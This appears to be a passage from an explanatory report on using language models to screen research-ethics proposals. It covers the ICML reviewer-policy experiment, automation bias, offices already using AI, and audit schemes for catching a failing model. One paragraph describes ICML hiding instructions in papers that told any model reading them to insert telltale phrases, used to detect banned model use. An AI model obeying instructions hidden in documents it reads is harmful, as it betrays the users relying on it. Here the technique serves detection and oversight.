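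Kim, Deng and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10% to the ban. Separately, they randomly assigned one of the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The table shows the results for the randomised papers.

| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
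| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

Only the difference in length was clearly more than chance. The senior reviewers who oversaw each paper also rated reviews 0.08 points higher, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, when the conference allowed limited use. Adjusting for length halved this difference, and the comparison of reviews of the same papers showed no difference in quality.

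The experiment doesn't show that relying on a model leaves judgement unaffected, because it compared two policies and many reviewers broke them. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Under the other policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as having the model identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed.

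Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 48% of the randomised reviewers' reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser policy. If letting a model write part of a review raised its score by half a point, a difference in use of only 13 percentage points would change the average score by about 0.06 points. The experiment could have missed that effect because its margin of error was about 0.07 points. Kim, Deng and colleagues also didn't measure whether reviewers noticed ethical problems, so the results don't show whether a model helps or hinders people in finding hazards.

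The experiment is more informative about whether reviewers follow rules. ICML hid instructions in the papers whose reviewers were banned from using language models, telling any model that read them to include two telltale phrases in its output. This exposed about 1.5% of the reviews, far below the share of reviewers who later admitted using a model. An ethics office that bans models, or hasn't bought one, should therefore assume that some committee members use them anyway.

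NeurIPS set up a closer test for its 2026 round, according to Baumann and colleagues. It randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work alone, with a model they could use freely, or with a model that gave structured help. Senior reviewers then judged the reviews without knowing which group had produced them.

### When people defer to the model

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Users' own reports don't help much in detecting it. In the ICML survey, 83.7% of reviewers who had used a language model said they checked its output very or extremely carefully. About 76% thought it had improved their reviews, and 57% said it had made them more confident. The randomised comparison of reviews of the same papers found no difference between the policies in either quality or confidence. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiment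 compared policies, not users and non-users, but they are a good reason to measure deference directly.

Baumann and colleagues call overreliance a well-documented risk and cite two studies from 2021. In one, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide before seeing it. These methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Neither study involved ethics committees, so the size of the effect in committees is unknown.

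The effect of deferring to the model depends on the model's sensitivity. In the example year, the committee alone missed four hazards. Suppose it uses a weaker model with a sensitivity of 60%, which flags 12 of the 20 hazards and clears the other eight. If members read the cleared proposals as carefully as before and catch 80% of the eight, they miss 1.6. If they read less carefully because the model cleared the proposals and catch only half, they miss four, as many as without the model. If they catch 30%, they miss 5.6, more than without the model.

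In general, the model makes the review worse when

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*) > 1 − *h*,

where *s* is the model's sensitivity, *h* is the share of hazards the committee catches alone, and *d* is the share it catches among proposals the model has cleared. With the original model, *s* is 90%, and even members who caught nothing among the cleared proposals would miss only two hazards. The most dangerous combination is a mediocre model and a committee that trusts it.

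Porsdam Mann and colleagues want to prevent overreliance on the model through training, clear rules about when human judgement takes precedence, and reminders in the model's reports that it can be wrong. But they also suggest starting human review from the model's preliminary report, which makes members more likely to examine only the issues it covers.

### Offices that already use models

Some ethics offices have started using language models, mostly for supporting tasks rather than the decision itself. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025) says the university's human research office uses AI daily to help draft feedback and other materials. It also advises researchers to think first and review every output critically.

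In about 2024, UTA IRB, an American university's ethics office, planned to have AI predict whether a proposal needs exempt, expedited or full review, a decision its specialists normally make. It also planned to automate record-keeping for the 10 to 20 submissions it receives each day, which is a much safer first use of AI.

The UK's Health Research Authority announced in *AI and the HRA* in September 2024 that it had tested AI on past applications, with the applicants' permission. It promised to share the results and hoped to run a larger pilot in 2025. Its plan for 2026 to 2028 covers research that uses AI and guidance on using AI to write applications, but lists no work on using AI to review them.

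The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, is further along. Healthcare Management's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms* describes AI that scans thousands of pages of trial data and flags possible problems for human assessors. Another tool checks manufacturing documents in seconds instead of hours. The headline attributes the faster approvals to both AI and other reforms, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

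None of these organisations seems to have published how many problems its tool misses or how many false alarms it raises. Their experience shows that offices find the tools convenient, but not that the tools are safe enough to replace a human reader.

### Running the model and noticing when it fails

An office that goes ahead with model screening should have each member read the proposal and record a provisional verdict and a list of concerns before seeing the model's flags. The software should withhold the flags until then, because the ICML survey suggests that busy people will not follow such a rule voluntarily. Members may change their minds after seeing the flags, but they must give a reason, and nobody can edit the first record.

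If members are not reading proposals carefully, their first records will shrink to a line or arrive a few minutes after they open a 60-page file. Deference to the model is harder to see, but the office can test for it by occasionally circulating a practice proposal with a planted hazard and a report that wrongly clears it. If members drop concerns they had already written down, they are deferring to the model. If members were losing skill, their first records would contain fewer of the problems the committee eventually confirms than they did a year earlier.

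Recording members' views before they see the model's output also makes audits more trustworthy. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose comparing the output with the committee's final decisions and retraining the model on the differences. But if members saw the output before forming a view, they may have adopted its mistakes. The audit would then count those mistakes as agreement, and the retraining might reinforce them.

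Reviewers who don't know that the model cleared the proposals should fully review a random sample of them. Finding one serious hazard in the sample is enough reason to stop relying on the model's clearances and reopen similar proposals. If the office samples 10% of the 1,784 cleared proposals and finds one with a serious hazard, the best estimate is that the model cleared about ten such proposals in total.

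Finding none is much less informative. With two hazards among the cleared proposals, the chance that a 10% sample contains at least one is about

1 − 0.9² = 19%.

Sampling 25%, the most that the 2026 US policy on dangerous biology allows for audits of "no" declarations, would raise the chance of finding at least one missed hazard to 44%. If the model's sensitivity fell to 50% and it cleared ten hazards, a 10% sample would find at least one about 65% of the time. Random audits detect a badly failing model fairly well but can easily miss a slightly unsafe one, so the office also needs to test the model on proposals with planted flaws. When the model only adds flags, the committee still reads every proposal, and the members' first records serve as an audit of all 1,784 clearances.

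The office should also retest the model after every update. It should keep a private set of sound and altered proposals, run the old and new versions on it, and check each verdict that changed, because two versions can have the same overall sensitivity but miss different hazards. A new prompt, a new rulebook or a round of retraining counts as an update, so a model that learns continually from the committee's decisions would need continual retesting.

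Providers sometimes change a hosted model without much notice, and the number of flags can reveal this. At 216 flags a year, the average is 18 a month, and random variation will usually leave the monthly number between 10 and 26. A month with 40 flags, or with three, means either the model or the proposals have changed. A steady number doesn't prove that nothing has changed, so the office should also rerun a few test proposals every week.

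**Confidential text** needs protection throughout. The ERC lets reviewers upload a proposal to their university's AI system only if the contract prevents the provider from storing the text, using it for training or showing it to unauthorised people. An ethics office could adopt the same terms and log every document the model receives. It could then detect leaks from its own machines by checking the log for documents no reviewer asked for, and network records for proposals sent to unapproved services. These checks would miss a member who pastes a proposal into a chatbot at home. Some respondents to the ICML survey suggested giving all reviewers an approved model that logs its use, which would remove much of the temptation.

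Finally, **authors should be able to appeal**. The office tells them that it uses a model and shows them any flag that affected the decision, along with the passage that triggered it. Someone who took no part in the original decision then reads the proposal and the author's reply. If many appeals succeed, the model is raising too many false alarms or the committee is accepting its flags too readily. If most of the successful appeals come from one field or from researchers writing in a second language, the model may be biased against them. If no one appeals, authors might not know about the model or might not be able to wait for a second review.

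Appeals reveal only wrongly flagged studies, because no researcher will appeal against a clearance. The people put at risk by a wrongly cleared study usually don't know that a model screened it. The consent form should therefore give them the committee's phone number, and someone should check every complaint about a cleared study against the model's original report.
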